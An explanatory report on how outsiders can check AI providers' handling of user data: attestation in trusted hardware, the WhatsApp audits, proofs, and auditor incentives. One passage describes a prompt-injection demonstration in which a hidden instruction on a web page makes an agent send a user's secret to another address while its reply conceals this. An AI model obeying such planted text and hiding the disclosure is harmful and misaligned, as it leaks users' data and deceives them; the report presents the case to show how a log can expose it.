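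On an ordinary server, an administrator can read the memory of any program. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area meant to prevent this. AMD's version, SEV-SNP, isolates a complete virtual machine with its own operating system. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's data before sending it to the memory chips, using a key that the administrator's software cannot read. It also blocks other programs on the server from altering that memory. Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), and some of NVIDIA's have a similar mode.

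Sealing the area achieves little if the operator has put spying software inside it, so the processor computes a hash of the software as it loads. This hash, called a measurement, is a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the software changes.

When a user's device connects, the TEE sends it a report containing the measurement, signed with a key unique to its processor. AMD certifies these keys, so the device can check that the signature comes from a real AMD chip. This exchange is called remote attestation. The report also contains a fingerprint of the encryption key that the TEE will use for the connection. Without this fingerprint, an operator could show the device a genuine report and then connect it to an ordinary server.

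The device also needs a list of acceptable software fingerprints. Companies update their software often, so a list built into an app would soon be out of date. The list can instead be kept in a transparency log, a public record designed so that readers can detect changes to past entries. The company must enter the fingerprint of each version before running it, and the device connects only to versions in the log. If the company also publishes the software, researchers can calculate its fingerprint, find the matching entry and look for code that leaks data.

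If a company runs malicious software, a log should leave evidence of it but does not prevent it. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes how an operator could get around an ordinary log by showing different logs to different readers, or by showing an old copy that lacks recent entries. To catch this, readers have to compare what they see or rely on independent witnesses.

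The last component is a relay, run by a different company, which sees the user's internet address but cannot read the request. It forwards the request to the operator without the address, so an operator who had broken into one TEE would struggle to steer a particular person's requests to it.

The relay protects people from being singled out, but their requests can still reach a compromised machine by chance. If one of a service's 1,000 machines is compromised and requests are spread evenly, a single request has a 0.1% chance of reaching that machine, but someone who sends 500 requests has about a 39% chance that at least one will.

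### Summarising a WhatsApp conversation

WhatsApp encrypts messages from end to end, so its owner, Meta, cannot read them. A model on Meta's servers would normally need readable text to summarise them. Meta built a system called Private Processing to offer summaries without giving itself access to the messages. When a user asks for a summary of unread messages in a group chat, the system works as follows:

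1. The app gets an anonymous credential from Meta. The credential shows that the request comes from a real WhatsApp user without revealing which one, and it lets Meta limit the number of requests.
2. The app gets an encryption key for Meta's gateway from Fastly, an internet infrastructure company, and connects through a relay that Fastly runs.
3. The app checks the attestation of a TEE on Meta's servers. It also checks that Cloudflare, another infrastructure company, has signed the software's fingerprint. If either check fails, the app sends no messages.
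4. The app sends the messages, encrypted with a key that only the phone and the TEE have.
5. The TEE passes the messages to a second TEE, where a model writes the summary. A model in a third TEE checks whether the summary meets Meta's standards. The first TEE verifies the attestations of the other two.
6. The encrypted summary returns to the phone, and the TEEs keep neither the messages nor the summary.

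Users have to trust Fastly and Cloudflare not to work with Meta. If Fastly and Meta combined their records, they might be able to match requests to people. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, point out that Fastly and Cloudflare have obligations to Meta, not to WhatsApp's users. Users' protection ultimately depends on the damage both companies' reputations would suffer if they were caught helping Meta.

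### Two reviews of the same system

Meta hired two security firms, NCC Group and Trail of Bits, to review the system in 2025. Bakos Lang and colleagues work for NCC Group. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) contains Trail of Bits' review.

| | NCC Group | Trail of Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 115 person-days | 12 person-weeks, plus five days checking fixes |
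| Main question | Does the system keep seven promises, such as storing no messages? | Could people inside Meta defeat the protections? |
| Method | Mostly reading source code, with some tests in development environments | Reading source code, and testing TEEs on normal and deliberately altered host software |
| Not examined | The internal systems of Fastly, Cloudflare, AMD and NVIDIA | The same companies' systems, and physical tampering |
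| Findings | 21: 3 medium, 14 low, 4 informational | 28: 8 high, 4 medium, 4 low, 12 informational |

Both reviews were broadly favourable. Trail of Bits found no sign that Meta could read messages during processing or that the system kept them afterwards. NCC Group confirmed that the system did not keep user data.

heise online's *Writing Help* adds the two lists together to get 49 vulnerabilities. But a comparison of the descriptions suggests that seven findings appear in both reports, which leaves 42 different ones.

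| Finding in both reports | NCC Group's rating | Trail of Bits' rating | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta could identify users by giving them different encryption keys | Medium | Medium | Fixed |
| Approvals of old software did not expire | Medium | Informational | Fixed |
| The app did not properly check whether the processor had current security updates | Low | High | Fixed |
| The app accepted AMD processors that did not belong to Meta | Low | High | Partly fixed |
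| Some settings could change without changing the measurement | Low | High | Fixed |
| The app did not check that it had reached the right type of TEE | Low | High | Fixed |
| The length of an encrypted summary could reveal something about its contents | Informational | Low | Not fixed |

Trail of Bits gave four of these findings its highest rating, while NCC Group rated the same four low. Much of the difference comes from the scales. NCC Group's overall rating combines the possible damage with the difficulty of the attack, while Trail of Bits rates difficulty separately. NCC Group considered the possible damage high in three of the four cases.

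The fourth case, the unmeasured settings, was a real disagreement about severity. NCC Group was concerned that somebody could change network settings without detection. Trail of Bits found that the gap was more serious, because the same settings file could make the TEE run malicious code while its attestation still looked valid.

The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many flaws both firms missed, by the same calculation that ecologists use to estimate fish populations. Trail of Bits reported seven of NCC Group's 21 findings, or a third. If it found a third of all the flaws, its 28 findings imply a total of about 84, and half of those would be in neither report.

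The estimate assumes that the firms searched independently and that every flaw was equally easy to find. But the firms examined partly different things while Meta was still changing the system, which reduces the overlap between their findings and pushes the estimate up. Flaws that are easy to spot are more likely to appear in both lists, which pushes the estimate down. The figure of 84 is not a reliable count for these reasons. Still, with only one review, Meta would have missed at least 14 of the findings, and as many as 21 if it had hired only NCC Group.

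Only Trail of Bits reported that an attacker who compromised a TEE once could reuse its attestation indefinitely to impersonate it. Meta now ties each attestation to a random number from the user's connection, so old attestations no longer work. Trail of Bits also found that the system did not verify the GPUs' attestations, and Meta fixed this.

NCC Group found that the software outside the TEE could attach a network connection that might let data out. It also found that the app skipped the transparency check if the server sent no proof. The developers had already noted in a code comment that this exception had to be removed.

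NCC Group also found a vulnerability unrelated to the hardware. Someone who joined a group chat late could write a message that made the model add a link to its summary. Clicking the link could send the newcomer messages from before they joined. Attestation could not have prevented this, because the TEE would have been running the software that Meta had approved. Meta stopped the app from making links in summaries clickable.

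### The risks that remained

Meta fixed 16 of the 21 issues NCC Group found. It also fixed 16 of the 28 issues Trail of Bits found, including six of the eight rated high severity, and partly fixed another four.

One high-severity finding that Meta only partly fixed was that the app accepted any genuine AMD processor. AMD sells millions a year, and Hess and colleagues note that keys from some compromised chips were already available online. An insider with such a key could have set up a fake TEE inside Meta's network. Meta now publishes fingerprints of its processors' certificates, which makes unexpected chips easier to spot. But outsiders still cannot confirm that nobody has tampered with the processors on the list.

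The other concerns the published software. To verify it fully, researchers would need to build the program from its source code and get the same fingerprint as the version Meta runs. Hess and colleagues thought that, in the system they first reviewed, a single engineer could have added malicious code that would probably have gone unnoticed. Meta has since tightened its internal controls and published more of the code, but when the review ended, outsiders still could not reproduce all of the software. Reviewers can examine the model and its instructions only under a confidentiality agreement.

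The two firms also describe the transparency log differently. Hess and colleagues call it a "public append-only ledger", while Bakos Lang and colleagues say it did not appear to be a log in the usual sense. Cloudflare signed and published each fingerprint, but the system lacked the structure that lets readers check that past entries remain. Hess and colleagues also warn that the arrangement relies on one honest company. Meta answered that an attack would require two companies to cooperate, and that later versions would replace this trust with cryptographic checks.

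Some data could also leave through the WhatsApp app, which the TEE does not control. In certain error cases, the app wrote the TEE's response to its own logs, which Meta engineers with the right permissions could read. Trail of Bits rated the issue low severity, and Meta left it unresolved, saying it relied on code review and on collecting little data. The app handles every message in readable form, and its source code is not public, so users have to trust it whether or not they ask for summaries.

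### What the auditor still has to do

If Service B, the chatbot that secretly copies prompts, ran in a TEE, its code would still decrypt each prompt, answer it and send a copy to the operator. The company could enter the code's fingerprint in a transparency log, and every attestation would pass because the machine would be running the logged software. Shiina and colleagues note that a TEE does not by itself restrict what the software sends over the network or writes to disk. Attestation identifies the code, but somebody still has to read it to find out what it does.

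Attestation makes reading the code much more valuable, because the auditor no longer has to assume that the machines run the same code. If the software is also reproducible, the auditor can put its fingerprint in the audit report, and users' devices can check for it on every connection. If the company later changes the software, the fingerprint no longer matches, so users know that the audit does not cover the new version, and the company cannot switch code between audits without leaving evidence.

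This works only if the measurement covers everything that can change the software's behaviour. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* describes two inputs that were not measured, the settings file and a set of tables that list the hardware for the operating system. The host could have altered the tables to gain access to protected memory. Developers should either measure such inputs or treat them as hostile. Trail of Bits adds that the developers would have found many of the flaws if they had tested what happens when a component misbehaves.

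### Attacks on the hardware

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are weakest against someone with physical access to the machine, which the operator has. In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that used a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory. The equipment cost between about $50 and $1,000. Together, the attacks affected TEEs from Intel and AMD, and some recovered the keys that sign attestations. Someone with such a key can make an unprotected machine look like a genuine TEE. Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind.

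These attacks matter a lot to a user who wants protection from the operator, but little to one worried about remote hackers. In a report that came out before the three attacks, NCC Group considered physical attacks on Private Processing improbable because they require access, special tools and expertise. It also assumed that the app would accept only Meta's own processors. The new attacks make the tools seem less of an obstacle.

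Trail of Bits recommended keeping records of who has handled each processor and fitting servers with protections that would reveal tampering. In the longer term, it wanted outside parties to verify these measures, which would require auditors to visit data centres as well as read code.

Even so, a TEE makes secret copying much harder. One engineer could add it to an ordinary service with a few lines of code, but with a well-built TEE, someone has to tamper with a server or publish malicious software where researchers could find it. The relay also makes it hard to target a particular person's data.

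Apple and Google have built similar systems. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone. The servers use Apple's own chips, so users do not have to trust AMD or NVIDIA, but they have to trust Apple for the hardware and the software. Apple committed to publishing every production version of the software within 90 days of logging it, and gave researchers tools to run it on a Mac. Apple also takes detailed images of each server's components before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors the checks when the server reaches the data centre.

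Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips and also uses attestation and relays. NCC Group reviewed this system too and found that timing differences in a relay could help identify users under certain conditions.

### Looking for abuse without reading prompts

Under zero data retention, by contrast, the provider's machines handle readable prompts, so the provider could break its promise not to keep them without defeating any encryption.

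Providers also want to detect misuse that is visible only across many requests. Aleah Houze of OpenAI, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, gives the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Either question could be innocent, but together they may point to a planned attack. A provider that deletes each prompt after answering cannot compare the two.

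Anthropic first responded with a 30-day retention rule for its most capable models, which it later softened by letting customers control the storage. Axios quotes the company admitting that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The customer's text stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys that the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests and send OpenAI only the category and severity of a suspected problem. OpenAI's staff cannot read the text even after an alert, though a customer may share it to appeal a decision. OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September.

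Such short signals limit what can leak. With ten categories and four levels of severity, for example, an alert would have 40 possible values, so it could not carry a sentence from the prompt. But if a provider secretly added a category for conversations about mergers, even a one-word alert would give away a commercial secret. So an auditor would need to check what triggers each alert as well as its length.

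The automated systems also have to read the text to classify it. The preview does not describe how a customer could verify which software reads the text or what else that software does. Customers would therefore need attestation, an audit or both to confirm that no readable copy reaches OpenAI's staff. The system is for eligible business and API customers, so it would not protect someone who asks about a blood test through a personal ChatGPT account.

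| System | What is meant to keep text from the company's staff | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp Private Processing | TEEs on AMD and NVIDIA hardware | Physical attacks; malicious code that reviewers miss |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Sealed servers with Apple's own chips | A flaw or a deliberate weakness in Apple's hardware or software |
| Google Private AI Compute | Isolated areas on Google's own hardware | The same, for Google |
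| OpenAI Private Safety Processing | Storage or keys that the customer controls | Software that reads the text and does more than it should |
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | Access rules, and a record of each time a reviewer opens a conversation | Staff who get around the rules; theft of the stored text |

### Logging every disclosure

AI agents pose a further problem because they often have to send information out of the TEE to do their work. An agent that books a flight must give the airline the passenger's name. Shiina and colleagues propose a rule called "confine or declare". User data stays inside the TEE unless the system first records, in a log the user can inspect, exactly what it will send, to whom and why. Their system, CORDE, enforces the rule with two TEEs, one for the agent and one for the log.

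In a demonstration, a user told an agent a secret and asked it not to share it. The user later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address. The agent obeyed, but its reply to the user gave only the opening hours. CORDE did not prevent the leak, but the user could find the outgoing message in the log.

The log has to be complete to be useful. CORDE numbers each user's entries and signs the latest number, so a user who receives entries 1 to 41 and entry 43 knows that entry 42 is missing. The user's software also sends a new random number with each request, and the log must include that number in the signed reply, so the provider can't pass off an old reply as current. The agent's TEE is tied to the log's cryptographic key, so the provider can't record disclosures in one log and show the user another.

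Shiina and colleagues tested CORDE on 723 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. The average task took 154.34 seconds with CORDE and 153.66 seconds without it, an increase of 0.44%. The agent succeeded at the same 13% of tasks either way. All 13,402 requests that left the TEE matched an entry in the log.

The percentage is small partly because the model was slow. Each log entry took about 43 milliseconds, and the average task needed 18.5 entries, so logging took about 0.8 seconds per task. If a faster model finished the same task in 15 seconds, logging would add about 5% to that time.

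CORDE's guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

- The TEE hardware works as intended, which the physical attacks call into question.
- Users or a trusted auditor have checked the software in both TEEs. An automatic tool checks part of the agent's code, but people still have to review other parts, including the program that runs the model.
- The provider avoids misconduct that users could detect. For example, it could hide a secret in an innocent-looking log entry, but it is assumed not to because the entry would remain available for later scrutiny.
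- Somebody reads the log. A user with thousands of entries may not notice the one that matters.

The guarantee does not cover leaks through timing or what recipients later do with the data. If too many of the log's servers fail at once, the records may become unavailable. The user would then get an error and might not be able to tell whether it was an accident or the provider wanted to hide something.

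### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything more. It relies on mathematics, so users do not have to trust a chip maker. The company first publishes a commitment to its model, which is a short string. The company can't later substitute a different model, and nobody else can work out the model from the string.

A proof of inference lets a company show that a particular answer came from running the committed model on the user's prompt. This would catch a company that gave users a different model from the one it showed auditors.

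A proof of training shows that a company produced the committed model by running a stated procedure on a committed dataset. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit et al., 2024) builds on this. An auditor can ask, for example, whether the hidden dataset contains a certain text, and the company must prove that its answer is correct. Proof that a user's conversation was not in the dataset would be much stronger evidence than a membership test.

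The main obstacle is computing time. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang took under 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters, producing a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. The run itself takes a small fraction of that time. Training is harder to prove because it has many steps. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove each step for an image model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take 104 days, and leading language models are thousands of times larger. Proof systems have become faster since, but a chatbot company would need a far greater improvement to prove every answer or a full training run.

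Even a free and instant proof of inference could not rule out that the company secretly copied a prompt. The company normally has to hold a prompt in readable form to answer it. Services A and B differ only in whether they copy prompts. Both run the same model on the same text, so both can produce a valid proof, which covers only the calculation that produced the answer.

Proofs of training have the same limit. A company could prove that it did not train its public model on a conversation, yet secretly train a second model on that conversation. If the company also had to prove that every public answer came from the committed model, it could not use the secret model to answer the public, but it could still use that model internally or sell it.

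Homomorphic encryption, which lets computers calculate with encrypted data, would come closer to closing the gap. The company would receive only an encrypted prompt and could not read any copy it kept. So far the method has been too slow for large language models, which is why the services in use rely on TEEs.

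## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor?

Even when software runs in a trusted execution environment, somebody has to read the code, and the company that wrote it usually picks and pays that person. Meta hired both of the firms that reviewed WhatsApp's Private Processing. A company that wants a SOC 2 report chooses an accounting firm, agrees a fee and can switch to a different firm the next year. The auditor's income therefore depends on the organisation it judges, and the users who rely on its conclusion have no say in choosing the auditor.

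### How the fee can bias an audit

This conflict of interest can affect what the auditor examines. If a company wants an audit of its API but not of its free app, an auditor who insists on covering both may lose the contract to one who doesn't. Desai warns that customers may then mistake a favourable but narrow report for an endorsement of the whole system. She also questions the objectivity of a firm that tests controls it helped to design.

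The conflict can also affect how thoroughly the auditor looks for problems. A customer who receives two clean reports can't easily tell whether each took three days or three weeks of work, so an auditor can win clients by charging less and doing less. An auditor who doesn't search old backups for deleted chats also avoids finding a problem the client would rather not hear about.

Even if the fee is the same for a pass and a fail, an auditor's conclusions may be biased because she may expect to lose next year's contract if she reports a fail. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators of the most capable AI also need the developer's cooperation to examine its next model. Either concern may bias an auditor unconsciously. These evaluators usually work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, so outsiders can't see how much control the developer had over the scope or publication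 of the results.

Measuring the bias requires knowing what an honest auditor would have reported. Researchers rarely know this, but a team studying factory pollution in India found a way to learn it.

### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories in the state of Gujarat, most of them textile plants. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to send the state regulator a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons and measure the pollutants in its wastewater and boiler smoke.

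The scheme already had safeguards. The regulator certified the auditors and required qualifications in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

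The researchers worked with the regulator to divide 473 plants into two groups at random. The 240 plants in the control group kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things over two years:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool. The flat fee of 45,000 rupees covered the cost of the work and left a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
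- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants in the control group, so the researchers could compare the auditors' readings with independent ones under both systems. The percentages in the table are calculated from the study's estimates.

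| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to surprise checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Reports that a reading was within the limit were wrong about 34% of the time under the old system and 8% under the new one. Assuming auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation, they caught about 35% of violations under the old system and 86% under the new one.

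Under the old system, auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit. For particles in boiler smoke, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. Only 19% of the surprise readings fell in that range, and 59% were above the limit.

Most of the 28.8-point difference under the old system probably came from false reporting. Some of it may have arisen because plants knew in advance when the auditor would come and ran more cleanly that day, so that even an honest auditor's reading was lower than a surprise reading. But plants in the reformed system also knew the date, and the difference there was only 5.4 points. Plants under the old system had less to fear from their auditors, so they are unlikely to have tried much harder to look clean.

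Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants in the reformed system. The reform therefore changed how auditors behaved and did not simply attract more honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed group than in the control group. The decrease was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. This pattern makes sense because the regulator mostly saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. A few extremely high readings in the control group also increased the estimated reduction. Capping the top 1% of readings lowered it to 0.11 standard deviations.

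Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They introduced the four changes as a package, so they can't determine which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that this change had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

### From chimneys to chatbots

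Duflo and colleagues believe that auditors in all third-party audit markets have poor incentives to report truthfully, though they caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. An AI company that hires its auditor has the same kind of influence over it as the Gujarat factories had over theirs. But three features of the experiment would be harder to reproduce in AI auditing.

Surprise checks worked because a second engineer could measure the same chimney. In some audits of AI services, a second auditor could similarly look up the same 25 access requests to see whether a manager approved them, or repeat a search for deleted chats. But if both auditors work from the same incomplete list of data stores, paying them for matching results would reward them for missing a store that isn't on the list.

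The Gujarat regulator could also cut off a plant's utilities, and had done so to about 10% of the plants in the year before the study. A SOC 2 report normally goes to customers rather than to a regulator with such powers, so an honest report of poor data handling may have weaker consequences.

Finally, the researchers had 42 audit firms to choose from in the first year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on evaluating the safety of the most capable AI. With so few specialists, random assignment could assign a team to a system the team doesn't understand. A new auditor would also need longer to learn an AI company's systems than to sample wastewater. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year when the work is complex. The experiment applies better to routine SOC 2 examinations, where many accounting firms do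 similar work for many clients.

### The Delve affair

Delve is a start-up that sells software to help companies obtain SOC 2 reports and other certifications. In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused it of arranging SOC 2 reports without real audits. Delve is allowed to help its clients collect evidence, but the accountants have to test that evidence themselves.

The accuser, DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, claims to work for one of Delve's clients and to have investigated with people at others. The post draws on a spreadsheet that Delve had allegedly left open to the public, exposing its clients' audit reports. Its main allegations are that:

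- Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent review, and the audit firms then signed them.
- Delve's software supplied ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place.
- Delve published web pages listing security measures that its clients had not implemented.
- Clients received nearly identical reports. Analytics Drift gives the alleged figure as 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports that were 99.8% identical.

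Delve disputes the allegations. It attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Infinity Compliance reports that in a statement on 4 April, Delve said "ongoing cybersecurity and forensics investigations" had prevented it from commenting earlier.

Templates could explain much of the overlap. Auditors use standard wording for their opinions, and clients with the same software may adopt the same controls. But a SOC 2 report should also describe the client's own system and any exceptions the auditor found. In a 20,000-word report, a 0.2% difference is 40 words, enough for little more than names and dates. If the alleged figure is right and covers whole reports, Delve would have to explain how hundreds of companies had almost the same systems and test results.

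Even identical reports would not prove that the auditors skipped the work. Their working papers would be better evidence, because they record what the auditors tested, when, and what they found.

The reactions of Delve's backers and customers are better documented than the alleged fraud. Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, and Delve's co-founder Selin Kocalar confirmed that the two had parted ways. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) also reports the split. Customers including Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x announced that they were switching to Delve's rivals, according to Inc. A customer might leave to protect its reputation without knowing whether the allegations are true.

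The anonymous writer DeepDelver also claims that Delve's clients could face criminal liability under US health privacy law and large fines under European data protection law. These legal conclusions are the writer's own and do not come from a court.

The post also shows why a client might accept a weak audit. The writer's company bargained the price down from $15,000 to $6,000, and Delve added an ISO 27001 certification and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the penetration test, it would have paid only $30 an hour. The writer admits that the company wanted to finish quickly and adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. If the account is accurate, the company's own customers were most at risk, though they had no part in the deal.

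### What the remedies would cost

Accreditation is a common proposal for improving audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest several tiers of accreditation for AI auditors, with a way to hold poor performers to account. This would help to exclude incompetent auditors, but the Gujarat auditors filed false reports even though they were certified, had to change clients regularly and could lose their certificates. Strict entry requirements could also keep out new firms when there are already too few auditors.

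Disclosing conflicts of interest costs less. An auditor could publish its fees, its other work for the client and any shares its staff hold. Readers would then know about the conflict, but it would still exist, and they would have to guess how much it had affected the conclusions.

Another remedy is to limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. Brundage and colleagues note that other industries often use a limit of 10% or 15%. An auditor whose clients all pay the same fee would need at least seven of them to stay below 15%. Only a few companies develop the most capable AI, so an auditor that specializes in them might have to audit most of them or take on other work.

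Cooling-off periods make people wait before they move between an AI company and its auditor. They reduce the temptation to be lenient with a former colleague or a future employer, but they exclude some of the people who know the systems best. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees work on narrow technical questions under a lead auditor with no such ties. They would also bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit. That rule could be difficult for former employees of private AI companies, who may not be able to sell their shares quickly.

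Paying auditors from a shared pool addresses the conflict of interest more directly, especially if the company can't choose its auditor. The money could come from an industry levy, a fund run by a regulator, or large customers. Audits could cost more in total, since the fee in the Gujarat experiment was almost twice what plants had been paying. Brundage and colleagues consider the evidence too limited to recommend one arrangement, but they want progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

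Having insurers pay for audits seems promising, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. This works less well for data handling that outsiders can't see, because the insurer loses nothing on a breach that nobody discovers.

Making auditors liable for careless or false reports has a similar weakness. Suppose an auditor can save $50,000 by skipping work and has a 2% chance of being caught. The penalty would have to exceed $2.5 million to make cheating unprofitable. If inspectors rechecked a random 20% of audits and always noticed the missing work, a penalty of just over $250,000 would be enough. Heavy penalties could also raise fees, encourage auditors to accept only narrow assignments and drive out small firms, and they do little to deter a firm with few assets.

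Someone therefore has to inspect the auditors. After the accounting scandal at Enron, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee firms that audit public companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit body for AI, which could examine audits and revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would have the final say on its standards. Accounting firms that issue SOC 2 reports already undergo peer review by another firm, but they generally choose and pay the reviewer, so the reviewer has the same conflict of interest.

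To repeat an auditor's tests, inspectors would need access to the company's confidential systems, which would expose user data to more people. The inspectors could also be corrupted. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results might have weakened over time if the engineers who made the surprise visits had begun to collude with the auditors.

### State laws and the White House accord

Three US states passed laws on AI auditing in 2026, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published on 28 October. The coalition is an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on some of the bills. The laws often call auditors "independent verification organizations".

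| Law | What it does |
|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Asks a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for these organisations |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a state registry of AI auditors, and bars anyone who isn't registered from offering or conducting an AI audit |
| Virginia HB 797 | Directs a state commission to investigate licensing and recommend legislation |
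| Illinois SB 315 | Requires developers of the most capable AI to have an independent audit every year, with rules on access, record-keeping and publication |

California's registry will make it easier to find out who may conduct an audit. How well a listing indicates an auditor's quality will depend on the standards that the working groups produce and how strictly the state enforces them. Virginia does not license auditors yet, but its legislators could consider a bill in early 2027. The Illinois law prevents developers from avoiding audits altogether. But it focuses on catastrophic risks, so an audit under it may not cover how long a chatbot keeps its users' conversations.

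A legal requirement for audits can achieve little if it is too narrow. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too limited to change employers' behaviour much. The centre also warns that a poorly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

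The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is looser than the Illinois law. It calls on AI developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of the company's board would oversee the findings and the company's response to them.

Desai criticizes the accord for not defining who is qualified to do this work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could claim to have had an independent assessment whether it hired a firm with no other ties to it and let that firm choose its own tests, or hired the consultants who designed its controls and limited them to a short list of questions. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent reviews of assessors' work. She adds that the cost must not shut out smaller developers.

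Desai's firm, Schellman, would benefit if the rules favoured accredited assessors like itself. Several of the people behind *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI, which would also gain from greater demand. RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) is a company press release. It compares the SOC 2 market to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books.

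These interests do not make the criticisms wrong, and some of the proposals would also restrict the people making them. Independent quality reviews would apply to Schellman too. A limit on income from any one client could force specialist AI auditors to turn down work from the largest developers.

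## How much of an audit does the public see?

If an auditor finds that a company keeps chats its users have deleted, the finding helps those users only if they hear about it. The company usually decides what the public sees, which can be anything from a badge on a website to a long technical report. Some laws now require publication. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices and publish their findings with some parts removed.

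### From a badge to a full report

| Form | What the reader gets | What stays hidden | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badge or certificate | The name of a scheme or standard, sometimes with a scope and dates | The tests, the results and any exceptions | TRUSTe's seal |
| Report under a confidentiality agreement | The auditor's opinion, tests and exceptions, for customers who sign | Everything, from the general public | A type 2 SOC 2 report |
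| Redacted report | The conclusions and some of the evidence | Whatever the company removed | PwC's assessments of Facebook |
| Full technical report | Methods, findings and which problems the company has fixed | The source code and data behind the findings | The two reviews of WhatsApp's Private Processing |

People with personal accounts usually can't get a SOC 2 report, which is confidential, and a customer who has read one can't warn them about the exceptions in it. A company can also commission a SOC 3 report, which it may publish. This contains the auditor's opinion but leaves out the tests and their results, so readers can't see, for example, how many access requests lacked an approval.

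Few users will read a long technical report, but journalists and researchers can examine it for them, which they can't do with a badge. For example, anyone who compares the two WhatsApp reports can see that the firms rated the same flaws differently.

When publication is voluntary, a company that fails an audit can keep the result private. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 providers mishandled data, and auditors caught half of them and wrongly failed 5% of the honest providers. Suppose a random half of the providers take the audit, and only those that pass publish the result. Then 570 providers publish nothing, of which 500 weren't audited and 70 failed. About 71% of the providers that failed mishandle data, but users can't distinguish them from the providers that weren't audited. Among all 570, about 26% mishandle data, not much more than the 20% in the whole industry.

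### What a reader needs to know

Diakopoulos writes that a strong audit is clear about which questions and thresholds the auditor used and how any sampling limits the results. Readers also need to know what access the auditor had, when the audit took place, what it left out, which problems remain and who paid for it.

Suppose a chatbot company announces that independent auditors have verified its deletion process. Its auditor could publish this instead:

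> In June 2026, we searched the main database and nightly backups for 60 chats that users of the free app had deleted between January and April. We picked the chats ourselves and could search both systems directly. The company had removed 59 within 30 days. One was still in a backup, and the company has not yet fixed the cause. We did not examine the business product or the tool that contractors use to review chats. The company chose us and paid us $80,000.

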